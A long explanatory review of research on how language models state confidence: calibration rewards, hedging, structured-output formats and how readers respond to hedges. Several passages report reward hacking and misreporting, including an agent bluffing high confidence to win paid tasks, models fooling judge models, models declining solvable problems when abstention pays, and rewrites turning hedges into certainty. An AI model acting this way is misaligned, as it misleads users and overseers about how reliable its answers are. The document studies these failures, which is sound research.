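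For the squared error, keeping the weight at or below 1 solves the problem. For the logarithmic score, Tan and colleagues scaled the penalty down by a factor of about 5.3 and limited how low and high the stated confidence could go. Under the scaled reward, a model can gain by giving up only at confidences below 1/203, so a floor at that value removes the incentive. With these changes, accuracy on the hard HotpotQA questions was 20.9%, almost the same as with the correctness reward. A floor could also solve the problem for the squared error with a weight of 2, but by the same calculation it would have to be 0.25, and the model could then never report that an answer was very unlikely to be right.

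### Rewarding the confidence separately

Another response is to stop the confidence reward from affecting the answer. Rewarding Doubt does this by fixing the answer before training the confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains both at once but gives them separate rewards. In its method, DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a special marker, then its confidence as a number. The correctness reward updates the model only through the text before the marker, and the calibration reward only through the number after it.

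They argue that a combined reward slows learning even when it can't be gamed. They prove that if a model is overconfident, and tends to be more confident in its right answers, the update that would most improve its accuracy conflicts with the one that would improve its calibration. This is consistent with RLCR's theorem that the best possible model is both accurate and calibrated, but it means that such a model may be difficult to reach through training.

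The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only, then prompted for confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO was about four percentage points more accurate than RLCR and only slightly better calibrated. Removing the separation made both accuracy and calibration worse, which is good evidence that the separation helped. But RLCR's reward may not explain the whole accuracy gap. The correctness-only model got 60.4% right when it wasn't asked to state its confidence, three points more than when it was.

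Separating the rewards removes the incentive to answer wrongly, but the confidence reward can still be flawed. DCPO rewards the model for stating a number close to a target, which is a weighted average of whether this answer was right and the share of right answers among several attempts at the question. As Tan and colleagues point out, the penalty is the absolute difference from the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule.

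If the two parts have equal weight and the model is right on 70% of its attempts, the target is 0.85 when this answer is right and 0.35 when it is wrong. Stating 0.7 puts the model an average of 0.21 from the target, but stating 0.85 reduces that to 0.15, so the model gets a higher reward by exaggerating. Similarly, it should state 0.15 when its real chance is 30%. DCPO's low ECE suggests that this did little harm in practice, but using squared distance would have removed the incentive.

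### Overstating confidence to win work

A developer can choose the training reward, but may have less control over the incentives once a model is in use. If users give a task to an AI agent only when it reports high confidence, and its provider is paid for each task, the provider earns more from high scores whether or not they are accurate.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models confidence reporting as a game between a user and an agent. A completed task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which takes 0.5 in effort, or pay the agent 0.1 to try. She should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 0.6, because her expected gain after the fee is then more than the 0.5 she would get by doing the task herself. The agent knows whether its chance is 0.85 or 0.15 and reports one of these two numbers. It receives the fee whether it succeeds or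 fails.

The game lasts two rounds, and the user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how capable it is. She has to delegate to see whether the agent succeeds. An agent that overstates its confidence may therefore earn a fee in the first round but lose her trust for the second.

Concern for its reputation isn't enough to keep a strategic agent honest. Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting is never an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side could gain by acting differently. If the user expected every report of high confidence to be truthful, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could bluff on a hard task without damaging its reputation. How much the agent bluffs depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it always reports high confidence. If she would stop trusting it after one failure, it may report high confidence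 on only some hard tasks. The agent can also benefit from understating its confidence, but only when the user believes that most agents are dishonest.

The researchers then put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in the agent's place. They told it the true chance of success, varied the user's beliefs and the importance of the second round, and collected 4,000 responses. The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

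These results show how the model responds to an incentive it has been told to pursue, so they aren't evidence that it would lie unprompted. The prompt described the model as "strategic", explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and told it to maximize its payoff. Changing the wording of the prompt also changed how often the model bluffed.

The model behaved similarly on multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when it was asked directly and by 19 points in the game. The average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers also fell in the game, from 0.285 to 0.139. Of the answers given a confidence of at least 0.9, 87% were right outside the game and 74% in it. Subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't fix this, because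 the scores in the game also separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

Scepticism about reported confidence is only a partial defence. Suppose only 20% of an agent's tasks are easy, and it reports high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. Most of its high reports then come from hard tasks, and it succeeds only about 36% of the time after making one. A user who knows this should never delegate to it. She avoids the failures but also loses the benefit of the easy tasks, which an honest agent would have identified for her.

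Arghal and colleagues estimate that the model's reporting would make a trusting user lose 68% of what she could gain from delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent reported. These figures come from applying the measured bluffing rates to an ideal, calculating user, and real users may trust the agent more or less than she does.

### Why hedges are harder to protect

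A developer can score a confidence field separately from the answer because the field has its own place in the output. A hedge is part of the answer, so whatever scores the answer usually scores the hedge too. A model can therefore raise its score by hedging too little or too much, depending on which the scorer rewards.

Human raters slightly dislike hedges, and reward models trained on their choices can exaggerate that dislike. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests this by adding an expression of uncertainty to the start of an answer. Every reward model in the study scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers, although a careful reader would want the opposite. When the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average. A correction described in the study, based on the reward models' hidden states, made the models more favourable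 to hedges on wrong answers.

The bias towards confident answers also affects numeric scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that when confidence scores were added to the end of responses, reward models systematically favoured high scores. A model trained with such a reward model would learn to write 95 as readily as it would learn to drop "probably". Language models that grade other models' answers have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that most of those tested marked answers down for expressing either certainty or doubt, but more heavily for doubt.

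Fixing one bias may strengthen another. Developers sometimes penalize long answers because reward models tend to favour them. Hedges are easy to cut, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a length penalty therefore pushes a model towards sounding confident, though the study doesn't test this directly.

#### Hedging everything

If a scoring rule penalizes confident errors but not vagueness, the safest policy is to hedge every answer. "It may have opened in 1864" is never quite wrong. Some tests neither reward nor penalize hedging. The grading instructions for SimpleQA, which *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces in part, allow hedging as long as the response fully includes the right answer. A hedged wrong answer still counts as wrong. A model's SimpleQA accuracy would therefore be the same whether it hedged every answer or none.

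A model can do well on a test of faithfulness by hedging every answer the same way. On Yona and colleagues' score, a model that never hedges gets 0.5. A model that hedges every answer to sound 50% sure would get 0.75, because its wording would be off by 0.25 on average across confidence levels from 0 to 1. That would beat the best result in their experiments, 0.70, using one phrase and no information about which answers were doubtful.

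One defence is to penalize excessive hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training image-captioning models using a judge model that compares the claims in different captions. To stop the captioning model from gaming the judge with systematic hedging, the method allows a certain number of uncertain phrases, with more for longer captions, and reduces the reward by about 10% for each one beyond that. Five extra hedges reduce it by about 39%. But the penalty only counts hedges, so it treats justified doubts about a blurry photograph the same as needless doubts about a clear one.

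A better defence is to reward the model for what a reader learns from its output. Under Band and colleagues' logarithmic reward, vague wording that leaves the simulated reader at 50% always scores −0.69, while wording that correctly raises the reader's probability to 90% scores −0.11. The model therefore gets a lower reward when it is vague about things it knows.

Even well-placed hedges can become repetitive. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often narrows a model's output to a few successful patterns, and that faithfulness scores don't penalize repeating the same hedge. This was one reason for their two-stage method, which trains numerical confidence scores before adding any hedges. Human judges comparing qualities such as variety, naturalness and helpfulness preferred its hedges to those of the strongest alternative method 96% of the time on average.

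#### Paying for "I don't know"

Declining to answer is the most extreme way to avoid being wrong, so a reward for it must be set carefully. Suppose "I don't know" always gets a reward of b, a right answer gets r, and a wrong answer gets zero. An attempt with probability p of being right gets pr on average, so a model gets more reward by declining whenever pr is less than b.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested such a reward on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that got 70% of grade-school mathematics problems right when it answered. When they set b high enough relative to pr, the model ended up answering at most 20% of new problems, so it must have declined many that it could have solved. This did not happen in any of their runs where pr was greater than b.

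The opposite failure occurred when two small models were rewarded for confident verdicts that nobody checked. The models had to decide whether a program was correct. They received a reward of b whenever they called a program correct, whether or not it was, and r for calling it buggy and giving an input that made it fail. If r was too low, the models learned to call buggy programs correct. Raising r helped up to a point, but when pr was three times b, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

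In a similar experiment with logic problems, training made the model stop giving the right verdict, but the researchers could still read that verdict from its hidden states.

#### When another model decides what is right

All the confidence rewards above depend on knowing whether an answer was right. Many questions have no answer key, so developers have another model judge the answers. The model in training can then learn to persuade the judge.

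In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, using judges that couldn't see the right answers. The judges accepted more and more of the models' answers, but accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. Better judges tended to be fooled less. If a confidence reward used these verdicts, a model could become well calibrated about the judge's approval but remain badly calibrated about whether its answers were right.

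*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judge models share a doubt about something and approve it less often, a model trained on their verdicts can learn to refuse it altogether. Using a panel of judges doesn't solve this, because the judges share the doubt.

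## What goes wrong when confidence has to fit a format?

A program can use a confidence score only if it can find and read the score. The simplest approach is to include a schema in the prompt, describing the required keys and the type of value each one takes. The model usually follows the schema, but the prompt alone can't guarantee that it will.

Constrained decoding forces the model's output to fit the schema. Before the model writes each token, software works out which tokens could continue a valid output, blocks the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In an invented example, the model has just written `"confidence":` and has a 0.6 probability of continuing with "unsure", 0.3 with 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.5. The schema allows only numbers, so the software blocks "unsure", and the other two probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The field will now contain 0.9 three times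 out of four, even though the model's most likely continuation was "unsure". A schema can also limit the number to between 0 and 1, but a baseless 0.9 would still be valid.

The same is true of any other field. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When only the prompt specified the format, all the entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. With constrained decoding, all were still valid but only 48% were correct, and every incorrect entry had the wrong duration. One request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

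### Missing scores and default values

Without constrained decoding, some responses have no readable confidence score. Cook and Song found error rates from 0.22% for the smallest Gemma 4 model to 0.01% for the largest. Smaller models generally made more errors, though not in every model family.

Researchers handle missing scores and badly formatted responses differently. Cook and Song treat a missing score as 100% confidence. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that read images, uses 50%. Tao and colleagues leave out responses that don't fit the expected format. Another option is to search the text for anything that looks like the missing value.

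The choice can change the results. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and states a confidence of 0.8 for 90 of them. Of those 90, 72 are right, so the stated scores are perfectly calibrated. The other ten answers have no readable score, and only four of them are right.

| Treatment of the ten missing scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the answers out | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
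| Count them as 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.204 | 0.40 |
| Count them as 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.169 | 0.60 |
| Search the text and find 0.8 each time | 0.04 | 0.184 | 0.50 |

The model's responses are the same in every row, but its AUROC is above chance in some rows and below it in others. Leaving the ten answers out gives the best calibration and raises measured accuracy from 76% to 80%. In a working system, a default of 1.0 would be the most dangerous choice, because it would give the least reliable answers the highest score.

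At the error rates of the Gemma models, the default could change ECE by at most about 0.002. Other models fail far more often. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested whether models decline questions that nobody can answer. In one experiment, Qwen3.7-plus appeared to decline every time, but 75% of its responses were unreadable and the scoring counted those as not answering. Strict parsing can also make a model look worse than it is. After further training, one of Aggarwal's own models seemed to produce unreadable output 13.2% of the time, but the figure fell to 0.5% with a more flexible parser because the model had only started using a different label for its decision.

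Software can also find the number but misread its scale. *Not One Belief (2026)* corrects an earlier set of results in which confidences already between 0 and 1 had been divided by 100 a second time, turning 0.28 into 0.0028. With every confidence close to zero, the ECE nearly equaled the model's accuracy. A model that was right 59% of the time had an ECE of 0.58, when the correct value was 0.50.

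### Is a broken format a warning sign?

In Tao and colleagues' study, small models that ignored the instructions were often also wrong. If that holds generally, a program should treat a malformed response as a reason for doubt, and constrained decoding would remove that warning by making every response look valid.

Ray's results suggest that it depends on the task. Three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters answered simple questions in JSON, with only the prompt specifying the format. Ray reports how many answers were right and how many were both right and valid JSON, so we can work out the accuracy of the malformed answers.

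| Task | Right, when the JSON was valid | Right, when it was malformed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True-or-false logic | 82% | 14% |
| Two-step arithmetic | 10% | 43% |
| All five tasks | 20% | 20% |

Malformed output was a strong sign of a wrong answer in logic but a sign of a correct one in arithmetic, and it was not a useful signal overall. The figures combine three models, so they may partly reflect which model was better at which task. A developer would need to check the pattern on the intended model and task before relying on it.

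Format failures also complicate training. When Tan and colleagues compared rewards that favour overconfidence with rewards that favour underconfidence, Qwen3-4B trained on DeepMath didn't follow the expected pattern. They attribute this to a high rate of invalid formatting, which lowered accuracy and so changed the apparent calibration.

### Confidence before or after the answer

A model writes from left to right, so the order of the keys determines what it can take into account. If "confidence" comes before "label", the model has to rate an answer it hasn't written yet.

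Averaged over the nine models Cook and Song tested, AUROC was 0.618 with the confidence first and 0.658 with the answer first. Every model did better with the answer first, with gains ranging from 0.004 for the largest Gemma model to 0.136 for Qwen2.5-7B. ECE hardly changed, at 0.217 and 0.212 respectively. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models (2026)* also reports that confidence is usually modestly better when stated after the answer, with the largest improvements in mathematics.

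*CALIBER (2026)* explains that the two scores estimate different things. Before the model starts work, its score can only estimate the chance that it will solve the problem. Afterwards, the score can estimate the chance that this particular answer is right, given the reasoning that led to it. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a certain kind of problem go smoothly and are right 90% of the time, while the other half go badly and are right 30% of the time. The model solves 60% of these problems overall, so the best score it can give in advance is 0.6 for every problem, which is calibrated but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Afterwards, it can give 0.9 or 0.3, depending on how the attempt went.

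A developer who trains both scores therefore needs a different target for each. The order of the keys may matter less if the model reasons before it starts the JSON object, which Cook and Song's models didn't do. The order is still worth checking, because software that sorts keys alphabetically would put "confidence" after "answer" but before "label".

### Templates that leave no room for reasoning

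A strict template can make a model's answer worse without making the model less confident. Aggarwal reported this in an August 2026 study of a different problem, models giving forecasts when they should decline.

Aggarwal asked twelve leading models questions such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, and let them give a probability, search the web or decline. The models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54% of the time when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In a related experiment, the rate rose from 24.5% with a minimal display to 36.8% with a panel of invented figures, about the same as with a panel of real ones (37.6%). Most of that increase came from three Claude models. Four other models never gave a probability, and three almost always did.

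The probabilities changed little. Between the bare question and the full panel, their average distance from 50% grew from 4.7 to 7.7 points, while the share of questions answered rose by 48 points. Someone monitoring only the confidence field would have missed the change in behaviour.

Aggarwal then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to decline unanswerable questions and answer the rest, using 540 invented cases, mostly about things like dice, coins and timers. When the prompt left room for reasoning, the trained models got between 88.9% and 98.6% of the answerable questions right, depending on the training run. A stricter prompt called for only a decision and a probability inside answer tags. The models then wrote no reasoning, and accuracy fell to between 46.3% and 77.8%.

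The models' accuracy fell from 95.8% with reasoning to 57.2% under the strict template, while their average stated confidence fell only from about 90% to 84%. In one run of a variant trained on slightly fewer cases, the model also answered all 48 unanswerable questions about cryptocurrency and weather, and gave a probability each time.

The strict prompt also differed in other ways, such as offering a web search, and Aggarwal acknowledges that the experiments can't fully separate the effect of the format from that of the choice of questions. But the models wrote reasoning in every response when the prompt had a place for it and in none when it didn't, so the missing reasoning is a plausible cause of the lost accuracy.

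### Does structured output harm reasoning?

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether a required format makes models less accurate, and *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the dispute began. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024) found that models were less accurate when they reasoned inside a JSON object than when they reasoned freely. The company dottxt, which makes constrained-decoding software, replied that the comparison was unfair because the two tests weren't equivalent.

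In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open-weight models questions in mathematics, science and logic, using the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. Asking for a format such as JSON or XML lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, while enforcing it accounted for a loss of only 1.6 points. Most of the loss disappeared when the models answered freely and then put the answer into the format as a separate step.

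Three recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same or only slightly lower when asked for a format. Enforcing the format could still lower scores. GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points when constrained decoding forced it to write XML, though not when it wrote JSON.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that constrained decoding can't hurt if everything else stays the same. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.5, and the valid tokens have a total probability of 0.8 at one step, 0.9 at another and 1 at every other step. Blocking the invalid tokens divides the answer's probability by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which raises it to about 0.69. The valid tokens' total probability is never more than 1, so dividing by it can't lower the answer's probability. The proof takes the prompt and the reasoning as fixed and assumes that the schema allows the right answer. A schema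 that requires a year and has no value for "unknown" breaks this assumption whenever the right response is to abstain.

Their results on ten open-weight models were consistent with the proof. Constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained output when the prompt and format were the same. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from schemas that included added facts about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters.

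Ray's calendar experiment seems to contradict this, but all its unconstrained entries were already valid, so the software had almost nothing to block. Something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt or a layout stricter than the validity check required.

The studies also count right answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if software can't extract it, so constrained decoding gets credit for making answers readable. Lee and colleagues look for the answer in other ways when the format fails, so constrained decoding gets much less credit in their results. In Ray's main experiment, constrained decoding reduced accuracy from 19.7% to 11% if right answers in malformed JSON count, as they would for a person reading the output. The drop was only from 12% to 11% if they don't count, as with a program that rejects malformed JSON.

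Together with the results on key order, these three studies suggest letting the model reason in free text first, then write the answer and then the confidence, although none of the three measured the effect on confidence. The format may not matter much for short tasks. When Cook and Song's models classified texts without reasoning, they were right 72.4% of the time in plain text and 72.3% in JSON.

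### Round numbers and fixed values

Models use few of the 101 possible values on a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions in *Beyond 0–100*. Each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a score of 100, and 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2 most often gave a score of 95, and 85% of those answers were correct.

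The scores still carried information, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88. But if 68% of answers share the top score, a developer who has time to check only half of the answers can't use the scores to choose among those at the top.

Dai and Wang found that a coarser scale helped slightly. They measured metacognitive efficiency, a form of discrimination adjusted for question difficulty. A value of 1 means the scores capture all the available information. A 0–20 scale raised efficiency from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick, and every other model improved too. A 0–5 scale was too coarse and gave the worst discrimination.

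Models still tended to give round numbers on unusual scales such as 0–73, and on a scale of 60–100 their scores stayed near the top. This makes the converted scores misleading. A score of 95 means 0.95 on the usual 0–100 scale, but on a scale of 60–100 it converts to (95 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.875, even if the model would have written 95 on either scale.

Training can narrow the range further. Aggarwal's training examples gave the probability of "yes" as either 90 or 10, so every answer had a confidence of 90%. The trained models sometimes wrote 50, 60, 70 or 80, which were never training targets, but they mostly stayed close to 90 or 10. The average of 84% under the strict template may therefore reflect the training examples more than the models' uncertainty. Aggarwal concludes that fixed targets like these destroy a model's ability to express calibrated uncertainty.

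### Omitted, overused and lost hedges

Hedges have similar problems, but software is less likely to catch them because a sentence without a hedge is still normal and doesn't cause an error the way a missing JSON key does. The reader will probably take the sentence as certain, just as Cook and Song's scoring treats a missing number as 100%. This happens often, since models rarely hedge unless asked.

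Stock phrases, like round numbers, can hide differences in confidence. If a model starts most answers with "I think", readers can't tell from the phrase which answers are doubtful.

Hedges can also disappear when a model rewrites a text. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an unusual finding. Qwen3-8B paraphrased the report with the disease as the definite cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the wrong condition.

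Five models rewrote sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A sixth model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain.

| Task | Outputs that changed the level of certainty |
| --- | --- |
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 38–64% |
| Rewrite a scientific finding as news | 44–75% |
| Paraphrase a radiology finding | 24–38% |
| Simplify a radiology finding for a patient | 13–27% |

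Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. The changes can also build up over several rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Changing the instructions reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

These percentages depend on a subjective judgment. The 129 people who rated a sample of the pairs often disagreed with one another, although GPT-5.4-mini's ratings were closer to the group's average than a typical person's. The direction of the change is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

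Summaries can also lose hedges and qualifications. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection (2026)* found that shortening transcripts of Japanese medical videos tended to remove conversational hedges. Formal hedges sometimes became more common, but not by enough to make up for the loss. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research (2025)* found that many models turned limited findings into general claims, for instance by dropping the numbers showing how many people a result applied to. Claude models overgeneralized the least.

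The evidence conflicts on whether less random output would help. In the study of scientific summaries, the least random setting made overgeneralized conclusions 76% less likely. In Belem and colleagues' experiments, always choosing the most likely next token changed the level of certainty more often, mainly by raising it. The two studies measured different things. A summary can extend a claim to more people without sounding more certain, so a setting that reduces one error may increase the other.

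## How do people respond to hedges and to numbers?

Psychologists studied how people read probability words long before language models existed, and found wide disagreement. In studies reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues, people used and understood "possible" to mean from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

Much of the variation in how hedges are interpreted is between people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, gives the example of one person who always takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Context matters too. People thought "possible" meant a higher chance when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common.

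### Putting a number beside the word

One remedy is to tell readers what each word means. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tried this with 924 members of the public, who read statements from US intelligence reports. US intelligence agencies have an official range for each phrase, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 5–20% for "very unlikely". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report writers meant.

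The researchers measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. If a reader takes the phrase to mean 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points (5 to 15) and together span 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

| Where readers could find the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the range |
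| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table, one click away | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of the people with the table or the pop-up used it at least once. Users would therefore probably not read a help page that explains a chatbot's hedges. Printing the range in brackets worked much better, but this was an easy test, since readers had the answer in front of them when they were asked what the authors meant. Even so, 18% of their best estimates fell outside the printed range. When the ranges were available, people who were better with numbers followed them more closely.

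The order of the word and the number also matters. Readers tend to associate "unlikely" with outcomes that never happen. According to the *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for European food-safety experts, readers still tended to do this when they saw "unlikely (20% chance)", but not when they saw "20% chance (unlikely)".

Hedges can also imply advice. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effect was "quite uncertain". Another group had given the two phrases the same probability. A table that converts hedges into numbers would give both phrases the same number and lose this difference.

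Ulmer and colleagues cite two studies, from 1990 and 1993, which found that people tend to prefer words when they give a probability and numbers when they receive one. But in medicine and intelligence analysis, where a misunderstanding can have serious consequences, speakers tend to prefer numbers too. A chatbot's user is receiving the probability, which is an argument for numbers. But a number can seem more precise than it is, especially if it isn't round. People usually take 50 as approximate and 52 as exact, so a model that writes 72% may sound better informed than one that writes 70%.

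### Hedges on medical questions

People may not act on what they think a hedge means. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Everyone could follow links or search the internet.

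Two groups saw hedges on half of the answers, written in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
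| System without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| System with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| System with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No system | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by six percentage points and raised accuracy by nine. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but these weren't statistically significant. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the results don't prove that first-person wording works better.

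Lower agreement doesn't by itself make people more accurate. When a system is right on half of a set of yes-or-no questions, its users' accuracy is

50% + ½ × (agreement with right answers − agreement with wrong answers).

If a hedge lowers agreement with the system's right answers and with its wrong answers by ten points each, people rely on the system less but are right just as often. Accuracy improves only if the gap between the two widens, meaning people rely on the system more selectively. The next table applies this to the study's results, using Kim and colleagues' exploratory breakdown of right and wrong answers.

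| Answers shown | Agreement, right answers | Agreement, wrong answers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

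In both groups, the gap was slightly wider for hedged answers. The hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong, so participants must have worked that out on their own. Their reports fit this explanation. In the first-person group, 34% said they searched the internet themselves for hedged answers, compared with 23% for unhedged ones.

The first-person group, however, kept most of its advantage on answers without a hedge. Within each group, accuracy was not significantly higher on hedged answers than on unhedged ones. Seeing a few hedges may have made people more careful throughout, or the first-person group may have been better at the task.

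The benefit also depends on how often the system is wrong. First-person hedges lowered users' accuracy by 3.0 points when the system's answer was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the answer was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, randomly placed first-person hedges would stop helping once the system was right about 74% of the time, and impersonal ones at about 57%. With a system that is right 90% of the time, random first-person hedges would lower users' accuracy by about two points. A model that is usually right therefore needs to hedge mainly the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

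### What readers can tell from an explanation

A model often has some information about which of its answers are doubtful, but most of it doesn't reach the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this loss in experiments with 301 people (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). The first group of 122 people read ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

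The models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for readers' estimates, which was not much better than chance. Readers were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. The models answered only 50% to 63% of these correctly because the researchers had deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. The same level of trust would be less misplaced in everyday use, where questions are easier.

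In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in both length and wording. Their confidence in the answers was lowest with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure" and highest with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a hedge. A long explanation may therefore undo some of the effect of a chatbot's hedge.

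Steyvers and colleagues then simulated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings for which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. No reader used a system whose hedges were consistently well placed, and someone who did might learn to rely on the hedges more.

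Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also had to choose an answer themselves. Wording that matched the model's confidence improved their estimates but not the accuracy of their answers. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they had good reason to doubt the model, which was right on only 39% of those questions, but they didn't know enough to do better and were right 33% of the time.

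This helps explain why accuracy rose in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people could look things up. A reader can learn from a hedge that an answer needs checking, but still needs a way to check it. People who doubt an answer but can't check it can often put off the decision or ask an expert, which the multiple-choice task didn't allow.

### When the hedge misses the error

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to testing what well-placed hedges can do. In one condition, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge only an AI system's mistakes. People's acceptance of those mistakes fell from 59% to 34%. Their acceptance of correct turns, which had no hedges, didn't change significantly (79% to 74%). The gap between the two acceptance rates doubled from 20 points to 40.

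No real system can place its hedges this well. When hedges were placed according to the system's own uncertainty, some errors had no hedge, and readers' acceptance of those errors rose from 56% to 62%. The increase is small and may be due to chance, but we would expect it if readers who are used to seeing hedges take a missing one as a sign that the answer is safe to accept.

Most errors from today's chatbots probably reach readers as unhedged statements, because models seldom hedge unless someone asks them to. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) note in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people tend to rely on a plain answer even more than on one that begins with a phrase like "I'm certain it's".

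Rathi and colleagues studied how models word their answers in five languages and how people respond in four of them, leaving out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 people who spoke that language and English saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages. With each question, they saw only the opening of an AI answer, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves.

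| | English | French | German | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when its wording was confident | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Both, if independent | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row multiplies the first two to estimate how often a reader would accept a wrong answer that sounds certain. This estimate was about 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. Japanese speakers relied more on every kind of phrase in Japanese than in English, including weak ones, so a hedge translated word for word may have less effect. However, GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were weak, compared with about 4% in English.

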